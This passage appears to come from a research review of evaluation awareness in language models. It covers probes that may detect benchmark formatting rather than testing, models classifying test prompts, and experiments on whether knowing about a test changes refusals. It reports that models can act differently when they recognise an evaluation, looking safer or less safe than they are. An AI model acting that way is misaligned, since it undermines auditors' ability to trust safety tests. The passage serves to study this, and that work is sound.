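A more basic problem is that these measures may detect the format of a benchmark rather than whether the model is being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the tests and real user messages as deployment, then rewrote user messages as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts.

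Training the probe on both formats in both contexts cut the first figure to 7.2% and raised the second to 100%. The retrained probe may still not measure awareness cleanly. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and such lines give little sign that they belong to a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset instead.

When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts, most of the earlier differences disappeared. The AUC of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 on transcripts to 0.491, slightly below chance. The highest score was 0.622, from a 1B model, and Qwen3 4B scored 0.554 with thinking on and 0.541 with it off. Instruction-tuned and larger models may therefore have done better on the original transcripts largely because they recognised the formats. Writing audit prompts as ordinary requests would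 remove some of these format clues.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

A model's awareness that it is being tested harms an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests on current models. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that verbalised awareness makes newer open models look safer than they are.

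The effect isn't always in that direction. Nayan and colleagues gave the 8B Llama distillation 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. Switching from the real to the hypothetical version raised signs of evaluation awareness in the trace from 1.7% to 3.9%, but lowered clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. A model that treats a request as an exercise may be less likely to refuse it, in which case the test makes the model look less safe than it is.

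Another experiment tested 35 models on harmful requests with and without an added sentence. Average compliance was 18.0% without the sentence, 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models refused only because they expected to be graded, calling the situation real should have raised compliance. Both sentences may make models more cautious, or models may treat being told the situation is real as a sign of a test.

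Nayan and colleagues found a significant effect of the added sentence in only 1 of 140 comparisons when they counted refusals by keyword, but in 21 when a language model judged the same responses. Keyword counts could be even less reliable for reasoning models, because a model can discuss refusing at length in its trace before it complies. Researchers comparing a matched family should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for the instruct and reasoning models, since a difference in the judge's accuracy would itself create a gap between their results.
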